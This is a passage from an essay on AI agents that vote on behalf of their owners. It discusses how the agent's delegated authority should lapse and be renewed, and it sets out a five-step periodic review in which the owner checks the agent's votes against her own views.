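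Organisations can also make expiry less harsh by adding a grace period, in which the agent keeps voting for a few months after the deadline while the service tries to reach the agent's owner. Extra time alone may not help much. If owners put off renewing as often as the newspaper's inert readers put off cancelling, 61% of those who wanted to renew would still not have renewed after three months. The service should also try a different channel, such as a letter or a call.

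Some systems base renewal on activity instead of the calendar. LiquidFeedback, a program for liquid democracy, can mark members as inactive after a set period without activity and stop counting their delegations. There seem to be no public figures on how many delegations this suspends. Einav and colleagues suggest a similar rule for digital subscriptions, requiring renewal only for dormant accounts. A voting service would have to count only the owner's activity, since an agent that votes four times a week would otherwise keep the account active indefinitely. Even then, an owner who logs in to vote on one question may not have thought about her agent's other votes for years.

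The organisation should also record lapsed authority separately from deliberate abstention. If a proposal passes by 400 votes to 300 and the authority of another 300 members' agents has lapsed, everyone can see that those members could have reversed the result. That could justify extending the vote.

The most promising reply to the objection is to ask for renewal when people are already doing something else. New employees returned the pension form with their tax papers. In the newspaper experiment, readers whose trial had ended could resume it the next time they hit the paywall, according to the design registered in the AEA RCT Registry. A voting service could ask when an owner overrides her agent, casts a vote herself or pays a membership fee. Asking only at the annual election would miss many people if turnout were as low as in the union ballots.

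### What a review should contain

A page with nothing but a "Renew" button would mostly test whether the owner can find the button. The unions' new ten-year notice isn't much fuller. By law, it has to say only that members may opt out and how to do it, and nothing about what the union has spent. In half an hour, an agent's owner could do considerably more:

1. She votes on five past questions before seeing how her agent voted, which takes about 22 minutes.
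2. She looks at the disagreements since her last review, including votes she overrode, and marks whether the agent was wrong or she has changed her mind.
3. She confirms or corrects the lines in her profile that decided the most votes, each shown with the date she last confirmed it.
4. She sees whether the operator has changed the model, and on which past questions the new model would have voted differently.
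5. She chooses whether to renew the agent's authority, reserve some subjects for herself, limit the agent to giving advice, or end the arrangement. The page has no option selected in advance.

Five random questions may not reveal much. After a year without a review, the agent in the example matches her 78% of the time, and it would still get all five right 29% of the time. She might then renew its authority without correcting anything, so the assumption that each review restores the match rate to 90% is optimistic.

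The service could draw two of the five questions at random and choose the other three from subjects where her profile is oldest or the old and new models disagree. This should find more errors, but those three questions would make the agent look worse than it is. If the agent got three of the five wrong, the page shouldn't show its overall accuracy as 40%.
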